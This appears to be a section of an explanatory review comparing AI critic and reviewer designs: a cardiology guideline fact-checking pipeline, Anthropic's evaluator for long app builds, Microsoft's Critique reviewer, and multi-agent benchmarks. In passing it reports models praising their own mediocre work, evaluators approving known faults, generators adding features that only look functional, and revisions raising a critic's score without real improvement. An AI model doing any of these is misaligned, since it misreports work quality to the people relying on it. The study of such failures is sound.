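Tanveer's results show that the trade can be uneven. Requiring approval from both self-review and gpt-oss-20b would have rejected 18 right answers, the same number as self-review alone, because self-review also rejected the one right answer that gpt-oss-20b rejected. Recall would have been at least 85%, and higher if gpt-oss-20b caught any of the seven wrong answers that self-review missed. Tanveer does not report how many of those it caught.

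In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the mixed pair of reviewers beat two reviews by the original model, but GPT-5.4's ability may explain much of that lead. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 planted errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference.

For most pipelines, adding a capable second critic from another model family is therefore better than giving the same model several more prompts. Once there are two critics, a compiler, a source document or a person may add more than a third model, because each provides evidence that the models lack. Hostile text in the reviewed work can also mislead its critic, so approvals from several similar models offer limited protection against it.

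## Cardiology answers checked against clinical guidelines

A medical answer can mix right and wrong claims, so each claim has to be checked against the source, whereas a program can grade an olympiad answer by exact match. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) presents a pipeline that compares each claim with guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. It also reports a manual audit of the critic's rejections, while most studies of such pipelines treat the critic's verdicts as correct.

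The four guidelines date from 2021 to 2025 and cover heart valve disease, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), heart muscle disease, and prevention. Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient from a published case report and ask how the guideline applies. The other 60 ask for facts, such as the threshold for a treatment. Baghirli, a practising internist, reviewed and approved every question.

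### From a first draft to a corrected answer

The pipeline has five stages:

1. GPT-5.4, the producer, writes an answer of six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into single claims.
3. A search program finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the critic, marks each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable and gives a one-sentence reason.
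5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the new version goes through stages 2 to 4 again. The pipeline allows up to three rewrites.

Only a refuted claim triggers a rewrite, so unverifiable claims pass. The pipeline automatically treats statements about the individual patient as unverifiable, because a general guideline cannot confirm them. In the patient questions, the most important sentence, such as a conclusion that the patient needs surgery, may therefore never trigger a rewrite.

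The pipeline is also less strict than a full stage gate, because after the third rewrite it delivers the answer even if the critic still refutes a claim.

Masimov and colleagues tried four methods of searching the guidelines and ran each three times on every question, which produced 1,920 final answers. For each question in a run, they used all four methods to check the same first draft.

### What the audit found

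The critic refuted 606 claims in the first drafts. The audit sorted them as follows:

| Audit finding | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the critic was wrong | 235 | 38.8% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline text does not contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

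Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the refuted claims were real errors, depending on the search setup. Counting every refutation as an error would have roughly doubled the error count.

The true share could be somewhat higher than 46.9%. Baghirli checked only the claims already labelled as real errors and moved a few of them to another class. No clinician checked the 235 claims labelled as the critic's mistakes, so any real errors among them would have stayed mislabelled. A stronger model later refuted 113 of those 235 as well, and if all 113 were real errors, the share would be 66%. Masimov and colleagues also leave claims from a different edition out of the 46.9%, although they count them as genuine errors in the final answers. Including them would give 53%.

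After grouping repeats of the same claim, the researchers counted 59 distinct real errors. In 25 of them, a number such as a dose or a cut-off was wrong. Another 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by recommending a treatment that the guideline only says doctors should consider. Only six were inventions, in which the answer cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

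### Repeated runs

A single run caught well under half of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together caught most of them:

| Search setup | Real errors among refuted claims | Caught by an average run | Caught by at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| Small passages | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71.2% |
| Small passages, right guideline only | 45.2% | 37.9% | 72.9% |
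| Small passages, right guideline and section only | 50.6% | 41.2% | 79.7% |

The last setup did best, but its lead is so small that it could be due to chance. It also had the advantage of searching only the sections from which the researchers had written the question.

Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where finding errors matters most. Their figures don't quite support this, because each run started from a new draft. An error that one run seems to have missed may never have appeared in that run's draft, so the table mixes differences between drafts with differences in checking. Finding an error in the second draft also doesn't fix the first unless someone compares the answers.

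A better test would check the same draft several times. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, using a similar pipeline for cancer guidelines. They collected several verdicts from the same model on each claim and found no significant gain and slightly lower recall. However, they merged the verdicts into one instead of letting any single refutation force a rewrite.

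The cardiology percentages also overstate recall, because the total of 59 errors leaves out any that every run missed.

### How correction can damage a right answer

The correction loop ends early when the critic no longer refutes any claim. Depending on the search setup, 85.2% to 95.1% of the answers that needed correction apparently reached this point. An answer may have reached it because the producer fixed the error, because the producer made the claim too vague to refute, or because the critic missed a mistake.

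In a hypothetical example, a draft correctly gives the treatment threshold for one group of patients, but the search returns a passage about another group with a higher threshold. The critic compares the two numbers and marks the claim as refuted. The producer then receives the claim and the critic's one-sentence reason, with an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. If the producer adopts the higher number, the answer becomes wrong, but the critic approves it because it matches the retrieved passage. If the producer instead writes that treatment "may be appropriate in some patients", the critic may also approve, and the doctor no longer gets the correct threshold.

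The audit found all of these outcomes. The table counts distinct claims:

| Outcome after correction | Real errors (59) | Right claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

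Correction repaired 38 of the 59 real errors (64%) and damaged 15 of the 75 correct claims (20%). As in Tanveer's mathematics experiment, the producer sometimes refused to change a correct claim. Correction also weakened 11 of the 18 claims (61%) that only another source supported.

The final answers still contained 76 refuted claims. The researchers judged 27 of these to be mistaken refutations and 49 to be genuine errors. The genuine errors included 26 original errors that the pipeline never fixed and 17 (35%) that correction introduced. Three more followed a different edition of the guideline, and three were new. The 17 include only errors that the critic still objected to. In the invented example, the critic approved the wrong threshold, so that error would not be counted.

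Part of the remedy is to limit what a rewrite can change. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, did this in a system that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. When the critics object to one section of a note, a program keeps the other sections unchanged. Instructing the model to preserve them had not worked. This safeguard doesn't help when the critic wrongly rejects a correct claim.

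Revisions can also raise a critic's score without bringing a note closer to the reference. Fatehi and colleagues examined 183 notes that a small model wrote over more than one round. The critic's completeness score rose in 176 of them, while the wording moved further from a reference note in 165. The critic gave higher scores to notes that listed every fact in the conversation, but the reference notes were more selective, and only 32.4% of them would have passed the gate.

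### Two error rates that count different errors

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. This figure counts only claims that the critic still refuted when the loop ended, so it omits any errors the critic approved. A binding gate could have stopped all 32 answers by holding back 1.2% to 3.8% of answers for a person to read, depending on the search setup.

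The number of wrong claims fell from 284 at the start of the pipeline to 49 at the end, about a sixfold reduction. Both counts exclude errors that the critic approved. The researchers also say that the pipeline reduced false content by roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the 284 wrong claims at the start with 32 wrong answers at the end.

Without seeing any model's verdict, Baghirli reviewed 100 claims that the critic had marked as supported in the first drafts and found that five were wrong. The sample deliberately included more doubtful claims than usual. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the claims the critic accepted were wrong, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

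Applying the estimate to all 14,274 accepted claims gives about 452 errors (range 95 to 963), or roughly one for every four answers. Some answers probably contained several errors, so the share of answers affected should be below 24%, but the study does not report it. The sample also left out claims marked unverifiable, which pass without any check of their content.

The five errors were small changes to real recommendations. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute for an episode of rapid atrial rhythm instead of the guideline's 170. Another gave a blood pressure target that wrongly excluded 130. One answer presented a treatment to consider as a recommended one, and one included too many patients among those who could safely exercise.

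The audit and the expert's review together allow a rough estimate of the critic's recall. The critic refuted 284 real errors and accepted about 452, so it caught around 39% of the errors. The confidence interval for the accepted errors puts recall between 23% and 75%. The critic rejected only an estimated 2% of correct claims, but more than half of its refutations were still unjustified because correct claims outnumbered wrong ones by about 19 to 1. These estimates are rough partly because the audit compared refuted claims with the guideline text, while Baghirli judged accepted claims on clinical correctness.

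### Using disagreement to direct human review

A second critic might help sort the good refutations from the bad ones. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and passages for all 606 refuted claims and for 300 accepted ones. The two critics agreed on 74.2% of the 906 verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.505.

GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 149 of the other 322 claims. Rewriting a claim only when both critics refuted it would raise the share of justified refutations from 47% to 61%. It would cut unjustified refutations by more than half but let through 50 more real errors.

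The critics disagreed less often about accepted claims, but those disagreements were more useful. GPT-5.4 refuted 11 of the 300 accepted claims, and Baghirli found that three of those 11 claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of 89 claims that both critics had accepted (2.2%). Masimov and colleagues therefore suggest sending disputed claims to a person first.

On these figures, a reviewer who read only the disputed claims would read fewer than 4% of the accepted claims and find about a third of the errors. The researchers are more optimistic because the second critic refuted three of the five errors in the review and marked a fourth as unverifiable. But the sample included every disputed claim and only some of the others, so it overstates the share of errors the critic refutes. Sending unverifiable claims to a person as well would catch more errors but create more work. The second critic,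 GPT-5.4, had also written the answers, so it was reviewing its own work.

A deterministic check may be a better addition. Masimov and colleagues note that a program comparing each claim's numbers and recommendation strength with the retrieved text would have caught four of the five errors, but they have not tested one. Such a program would depend on finding the right passage, just as the number checks in Singh and Pawar's report pipeline depended on having the right figures.

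### Cost and delay

The average run cost $0.0165 and used about 33,000 input tokens, mostly to split the answer and check its claims. The answers were six or seven sentences long. A standalone run would cost a little more, because the four search setups shared the cost of a first draft.

The second critic was much more expensive. Its 906 verdicts cost $6.34, or about 0.7 cents each. An average answer had seven or eight accepted claims, so checking all of them with the second critic would add around five cents, three times the cost of the original run. These figures exclude the expert's time, which would probably be the largest expense in a system that sent disputed claims to a doctor.

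Masimov and colleagues do not report latency. Vladika and colleagues give no times either, but say that their similar pipeline was slower than generating the first answer alone and used about ten times as many tokens.

Fatehi and colleagues measured a median delay of 57.5 seconds per round and 60.5 seconds per note in their system for clinical notes, with GPT-4.1 as the producer. The two figures are close because most notes passed in the first round. Verification accounted for 91% of the $0.117 spent on each note. A minute may be acceptable for a note that a doctor signs later, but it is a long wait for an answer during a consultation.

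### What remains unknown about clinical use

The cardiology study did not compare its design with an alternative. Its producer wrote every draft without the guidelines, which helped the researchers study errors but probably also caused more of them. A simpler system could give the producer the relevant passages first, which might prevent some of the errors.

Vladika and colleagues started from drafts written that way, and checking still helped. On 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer conferences, it improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. On three sets of simpler questions, it improved 8% to 20% of the answers and made up to 8% worse. The critic's rejections were justified 66% to 100% of the time, more often than in the cardiology study, but the critic missed about half of the wrong claims in three of the four sets.

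Self-review helped GPT-4o more than claim checking did. On an automated test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, it raised the model's score by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for claim checking. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, claim checking helped more, adding 4.4 points compared with 0.8 for self-review. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own.

Whether a critic helps can also depend on the type of question. In *SentryLine*, Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of a system that answers questions about cancer guidelines. With DeepSeek-R1 as the producer, a critic that checks facts cut the share of wrong answers to factual questions from 10.3% to 2.6%. These percentages imply a drop from four wrong answers to one, out of only 39 questions. On questions that set an outdated recommendation against the current one, the same critic raised the error rate from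 5.6% to 9.3%. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tried the system in a clinic.

No doctor used the cardiology answers to treat a patient, and one internist, a co-author, made all the clinical judgements. The study therefore can't show whether doctors would notice the errors that remain. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

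The sources also made some wrong answers more convincing. When a physician was right and the AI system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A cardiology pipeline that showed its guideline passages could have the same effect, because an estimated 3.2% of the claims marked as supported are wrong, and each of these has a passage that appeared to back it.

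## Reviewers in long software builds and research reports: Anthropic and Microsoft

The cardiology pipeline checked answers of six or seven sentences. Anthropic and Microsoft have each described a reviewer for much longer work, namely applications that take hours to build and research reports that draw on many sources. Anthropic's reviewer can fail the work and send it back, whereas Microsoft's seems only to edit it.

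### Anthropic's evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a system that builds a web application from a request of one to four sentences. Claude, Anthropic's language model, fills three roles. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator (the producer) writes the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator (the critic) tests it. Each round of work on a feature is called a sprint.

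The planner avoids technical detail, because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built on it. But a broad aim such as "users can edit a level" is hard to test. So before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on a "sprint contract". The contract for one level editor had 27 criteria. In the Isotopes system a person approves the criteria, but here two copies of the same model settle them, so any misreading of the request that they share will end up in the contract.

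After the sprint, the evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots in a browser. It also tests the server and the database. In a program for making video games, it found these faults among others:

| What the contract required | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended |
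| The user can delete a character's starting point | The Delete key needed two settings, but a click changed only one |
| Another program can reorder the animation frames | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic staff, reports that the ordering fault had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code separately. Running the whole program gave the evaluator evidence that the unit tests did not.

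The evaluator scores each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint fails if any score falls below its minimum, so good visual design can't make up for a broken feature. The generator then receives detailed feedback on the faults. This is a stage gate, although Rajasekaran doesn't say how many times a sprint may fail or what happens if it never passes.

### Making the evaluator strict

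Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. Having a separate agent review the work did not solve this by itself, because that agent was also Claude and was also lenient toward work by language models. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs.

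Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to prevent them. After several rounds, the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable. Rajasekaran found tuning the evaluator far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker suggests that this is because finding fault takes less skill than producing better work. A separate evaluator also has no earlier decisions of its own to defend.

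These explanations are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that tests them. It also doesn't report the evaluator's recall or false rejection rate. Stricter instructions can raise both rates, as they did in *Critical or Compliant?*.

An earlier experiment with web page designs suggests that some of the benefit comes from the written criteria. The generator and the evaluator both received criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Even before any evaluator feedback, the first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. Writing down criteria costs much less than repeated review, so a fair test of an evaluator should also give them to the single agent used for comparison.

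The design runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. In those cases, a pipeline that keeps only the latest version would lose the better design.

### What the builds cost

For the game maker, Rajasekaran ran the same one-sentence request through a single agent and the full system, both using Claude Opus 4.5:

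| Design | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked finished, but the game did not work. Its characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the keyboard. The full system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though the character sank into a platform and then reached a wall too high to jump.

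The full system cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long, but review accounts for only part of that difference. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features, including sound effects, animation and an AI assistant for designing levels, so the full system built a much larger program. Rajasekaran reports no costs for a version with the planner but no evaluator, so the cost of review can't be separated from the cost of building the larger program. It is also unclear whether the single agent could have repaired the keyboard fault after one complaint from the user. Prabaker presents the full system as an expensive experiment and does not recommend it as an efficient default.

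The costs of a later build are easier to interpret. Using the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, a simplified system built a program for composing and recording music in a browser:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First review | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second review | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
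| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third review | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three reviews cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, and the repairs cost $42.77. Together, the reviews and repairs added about 74% to the cost and time of planning and the first build. In the Isotopes accounts, where the first review counts as part of the first iteration, retries added 63% to the credits. Counted the same way, retries added 67% to the cost here. The similarity may be a coincidence, since this is a single build, but in both systems a budget for only the first pass would have been far too small.

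This spending led to some important repairs. The first review found that users could not move clips of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button changed its appearance without recording anything. Rajasekaran does not report what the third review found, so it is unclear whether the program met its specification.

The evaluator could operate the music program but could not hear the music, so a stricter prompt would not have helped. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

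This evidence comes from only a few builds. Rajasekaran reports one run of each design for the game maker and no single-agent run for the music program. Rajasekaran also designed the system, tuned the evaluator to match personal judgement, and assessed the finished programs. The builds show that an evaluator can find serious faults by using a program, but not how often it does or how much of the improvement depends on it.

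### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Anthropic's earlier system for long builds used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to rush to finish its work as it neared its context limit. To prevent this, the system regularly started a new agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly did not rush in this way, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts.

When Opus 4.6 was released, Rajasekaran first tried cutting the system back drastically, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build, but kept the planner because the generator built a less complete application without it. The evaluator was still needed because the generator left out details or added features that only looked functional.

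Late checks also worked well for Zou and colleagues' coding agents, but they add time when they find a large gap. The second build of the music program, for example, took over an hour.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Many builds that needed an evaluator with Opus 4.5 no longer needed one with Opus 4.6, where it became "unnecessary overhead", though it still helped with the parts that were hard for the generator. The reasoning is sound, because a reliable generator makes few errors to catch, but all its work still has to be reviewed.

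It is hard to know in advance which tasks are difficult enough to justify an evaluator. The single agent's game maker looked finished, and its faults became clear only when someone tried to play a game. A team could review a sample of its builds, count the serious faults, and repeat this with each new model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that systems like this contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses that go out of date as the model improves. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the level of difficulty at which an evaluator is worth using has probably changed again.

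### Microsoft's reviewer edits the report

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from the web and a user's work files. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique, in which an OpenAI GPT model plans the research, gathers sources and writes a draft. A Claude model then reviews the draft before the user receives the result.

According to the announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, the report fully answers the request, and precise citations support every key claim. The reviewer then "generates an enhanced report". Microsoft's user guide likewise describes a step that "checks and improves" the draft before delivery.

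Neither document describes a way for Claude to reject a draft, return it to GPT or withhold it from the user. The announcement mentions a "feedback loop", but the steps it describes run in one direction. On this evidence, Critique is an editing stage and lacks the veto that defines a stage gate. Thurrott's *Microsoft's Researcher AI Agent Can Now Make GPT and Claude Models Work* quotes Microsoft as expecting the process to become "bidirectional". That probably means Claude could draft and GPT could review, though it might mean sending comments back to the model that wrote the draft.

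| | Anthropic's gate | Microsoft's editing stage |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer produces | Scores and a list of faults | A revised report |
| Who changes the work | The generator | The reviewer |
| Who checks the changes | The evaluator, in the next round | Nobody, according to the documentation |
| What happens to poor work | It goes back for repair | The reviewer improves it, and the user receives it |

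A producer can't ignore an editing stage, whereas correct criticism often had no effect in Yang and colleagues' mathematics pipeline. A single round of editing also limits cost and delay.

The weakness is that nothing checks the reviewer's edits. Suppose a draft correctly says a company has 1,200 staff, and the reviewer changes this to 1,500, based on an article that also counts contractors. The wrong figure goes straight to the user. At a gate, the same reviewer might have wrongly rejected the draft, but the producer could have kept its figure, as Tanveer's producer usually did.

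An editor must also deliver a report even when the sources can't support an answer. It can delete claims or add warnings, but the documents don't describe an option to refuse. An editing stage therefore suits reports that are usually sound but need improvement, while a gate is better for work that should not go out with a serious error.

Researcher also has a mode called Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report. Another model summarises where they agree and differ, and the user decides what to believe. This comparison can't reveal an error that both reports make.

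### What the DRACO score measures

Microsoft tested Critique on a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, described in *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 100 research tasks in ten fields, including finance, law and medicine. The tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's research agent, mostly ones that had left users dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific.

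Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy and the rest on depth of analysis, presentation and citations. A language model judges whether the report meets each criterion. Criteria carry different weights, and those that describe faults have negative weights. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights, limited to the range 0% to 100%. For example, if the positive weights add up to 200, a report that earns 130 points and loses 10 for an unsupported claim scores 60%.

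Microsoft reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, a relative gain of 13.88%. The judge was GPT-5.2, which gave Perplexity's agent 50.4% in *DRACO*, so Critique must have scored about 57.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the same Perplexity agent scored 70.5%. A 7.0-point lead over that score would be a relative gain of 9.9%, so the percentage depends heavily on the judge.

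The lead has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution, because Perplexity's agent is another company's product with its own search system, instructions and models. Other results in *DRACO* show how much such differences matter. Under the same judge, replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the score of Perplexity's agent by 7.1 points. Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and coding tools scored 7.7 points lower than Perplexity's agent running on the same model.

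### Researcher with and without the reviewer

A second test in Microsoft's announcement is more informative. It compares Critique with the single-model version of Researcher, again with GPT-5.2 as judge:

| Part of the score | Gain with Critique |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 points |
| Presentation | 3.04 points |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 points |

Citation quality also improved, mainly through better use of sources already found. The announcement's text doesn't state the overall gain. If Microsoft scored each part as a percentage, as *DRACO* does, the overall gain should be around three points. That would be less than half of the 7.0-point lead over Perplexity, and it would mean Researcher was already ahead without a reviewer.

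The gains are statistically significant for every part of the score and in eight of the ten fields. The two exceptions are academic questions and searches for obscure facts, where results varied widely. But the gain in factual accuracy is small in practical terms. Each task has about 20 factual criteria, so if they carried equal weight, a gain of 2.58 points would mean roughly one more criterion met for every two reports.

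That figure is also a net result, and the announcement does not include separate counts of repairs and damage. Separate counts matter especially here because no later check can catch the editor's mistakes.

Microsoft does not report a test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so the gain might come from a second pass of any kind. Tanveer's controlled comparison provides stronger evidence on using a critic from another vendor, but that evidence is still inconclusive. DRACO uses public sources, so it does not test how well Claude checks claims drawn from a company's own emails and files.

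Even in March 2026, the claim that Critique offered the best research quality rested on a comparison with a limited set of systems. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from *DRACO*, and The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* notes that the comparison omitted OpenAI's newer research agent based on GPT-5. Later systems have much higher published scores, but many come from other judges. Steel.dev's *DRACO* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another, in tests by two different companies. Critique's 57.4% therefore can't be ranked against those results.

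### Delay, price and availability

Microsoft's announcement and user guide do not disclose how much time or computation Critique adds. Customers pay for Researcher through a monthly licence for each user, so the cost of the extra review does not appear as a charge per report.

*DRACO* gives some idea of how long a research report takes without Critique. Perplexity's agent took about four minutes with Opus 4.6 and read nearly 780,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's agent took 30 minutes with its o3 model. A single review that mostly reuses existing sources should take less time than the research, but a long report could still take minutes to check and rewrite.

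Critique became available on 30 March 2026 to organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. An administrator must allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use it. Microsoft originally planned to run Critique whenever users left the model choice on "Auto". In April it revised its notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*, to say that users must select "Critique" themselves. The second model therefore reviews a report only if the user selects Critique.

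Microsoft's product roadmap first listed general release for July 2026. By August, Microsoft had moved the date to December and still listed the feature as in development. The contents list of Microsoft's *What's New in Microsoft Copilot* for November 2026, published on 30 November, mentions neither Researcher nor Critique.

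## Tool chaining, sub-agents and central checking compared in 260 configurations

The argument for a stage gate is that it could address a weakness in each of the two rival designs. Tool chaining relies on self-review, so a separate critic adds a second judgement. Parallel sub-agents can make conflicting assumptions, which a critic may spot if it reviews the merged result.

Every handoff between agents can lose information, and a critic adds another handoff. A single agent has the whole history of the task. Whether a second judgement is worth the lost context probably depends on the task. Two companies that build agents seemed at first to disagree about this.

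### What Cognition and Anthropic advised

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, quotes its conclusion that running agents in collaboration "only results in fragile systems". In Cognition's example, two sub-agents build parts of a Flappy Bird clone without seeing each other's work, and the parts don't fit together. Giving both agents the full task doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices that the other can't see. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the loss of information to a game of telephone.

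In the same month, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, it beat a single agent by more than 90% in Anthropic's internal tests, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. According to figures quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use.

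That extra computation may explain much of the gain. The Decoder reports that token use accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests. A fairer comparison would give a single agent four times its usual amount of computation.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than it appears from their headlines. Anthropic's system mostly reads, and two agents can read different sources without interfering with each other. Cognition's agents write code, where one part depends on another. Anthropic also said its design was less effective for closely connected tasks such as coding.

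Their later advice is closer still. In January 2026, Anthropic published a guide that, according to gu-log (2026), tells most teams they don't need multiple agents. Blockchain News reports Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Ten months after its original post, Cognition wrote that "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes.

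One system in that class comes from Cognition, which had earlier rejected parallel sub-agents. It pairs a coding agent with a separate review agent, much like a producer and a critic. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that the reviewer catches about two bugs in each proposed code change, 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's own figures, and they don't include the reviewer's false alarm rate.

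### Five designs on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared designs more systematically. In the version revised in 2026, the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The five designs are:

- Single agent: one agent works alone by tool chaining.
- Independent agents: three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
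- Central coordination: an orchestrator divides the task among three sub-agents, checks what they return and combines it, over up to five rounds.
- Peer debate: three agents discuss the task for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs sub-agents that can also message each other.

The overhead figures count reasoning turns, meaning exchanges in which a model responds:

| Design | Turns per task | Extra turns | "Error amplification" |
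|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central coordination | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues say that they gave all the designs equal budgets of iterations and tokens to isolate the effect of coordination. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could run 10 iterations, while the three sub-agents under central coordination could run up to 45 in total. The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as central coordination, although both had an average success rate of about 46%. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would have been nearly equal. The multi-agent designs may therefore have used more computation, as Anthropic's research system did.

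### Finance gained and planning lost

The table gives the average scores in percent. The last two benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the others used 50 to 100.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordination | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
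| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

Compared with a single agent, central coordination raised the finance score by 80.8% and lowered the planning score by 50.3%. In the run records for one financial task, three sub-agents separately examined regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and explored them less fully, which may explain the gain in finance.

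In a planning task, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft a wall. The multi-agent system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, but only the third was necessary. The job was too small to divide, and the agents spent their budget on messages about it.

A stage gate doesn't have to divide the work like this, so the planning result is strong evidence against splitting up a sequential task but weak evidence against having a critic review it.

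The finance result is weaker evidence for checking than it might seem. The independent agents raised the score from 35% to 55% without any checking, which is about 70% of the gain under central coordination. Checking could explain the remaining gain of about eight percentage points, but some of it may have other causes, because the orchestrator also planned the work and combined the answers, and its team took more than twice as many turns.

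### What 17.2 against 4.4 measures

The most quoted finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These multipliers cannot describe how often the agents gave wrong answers. The single agent failed 53% of the tasks in the four benchmarks that the averages cover, so no design could have failed even twice as often.

The ratio of failure rates is much smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. Their average success rates imply failure rates of 63.0% for independent agents, 53.7% for central coordination and 53.4% for a single agent. Relative to a single agent, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for central coordination. On these benchmarks, central coordination avoided the extra failures of independent agents but did no better than a single agent.

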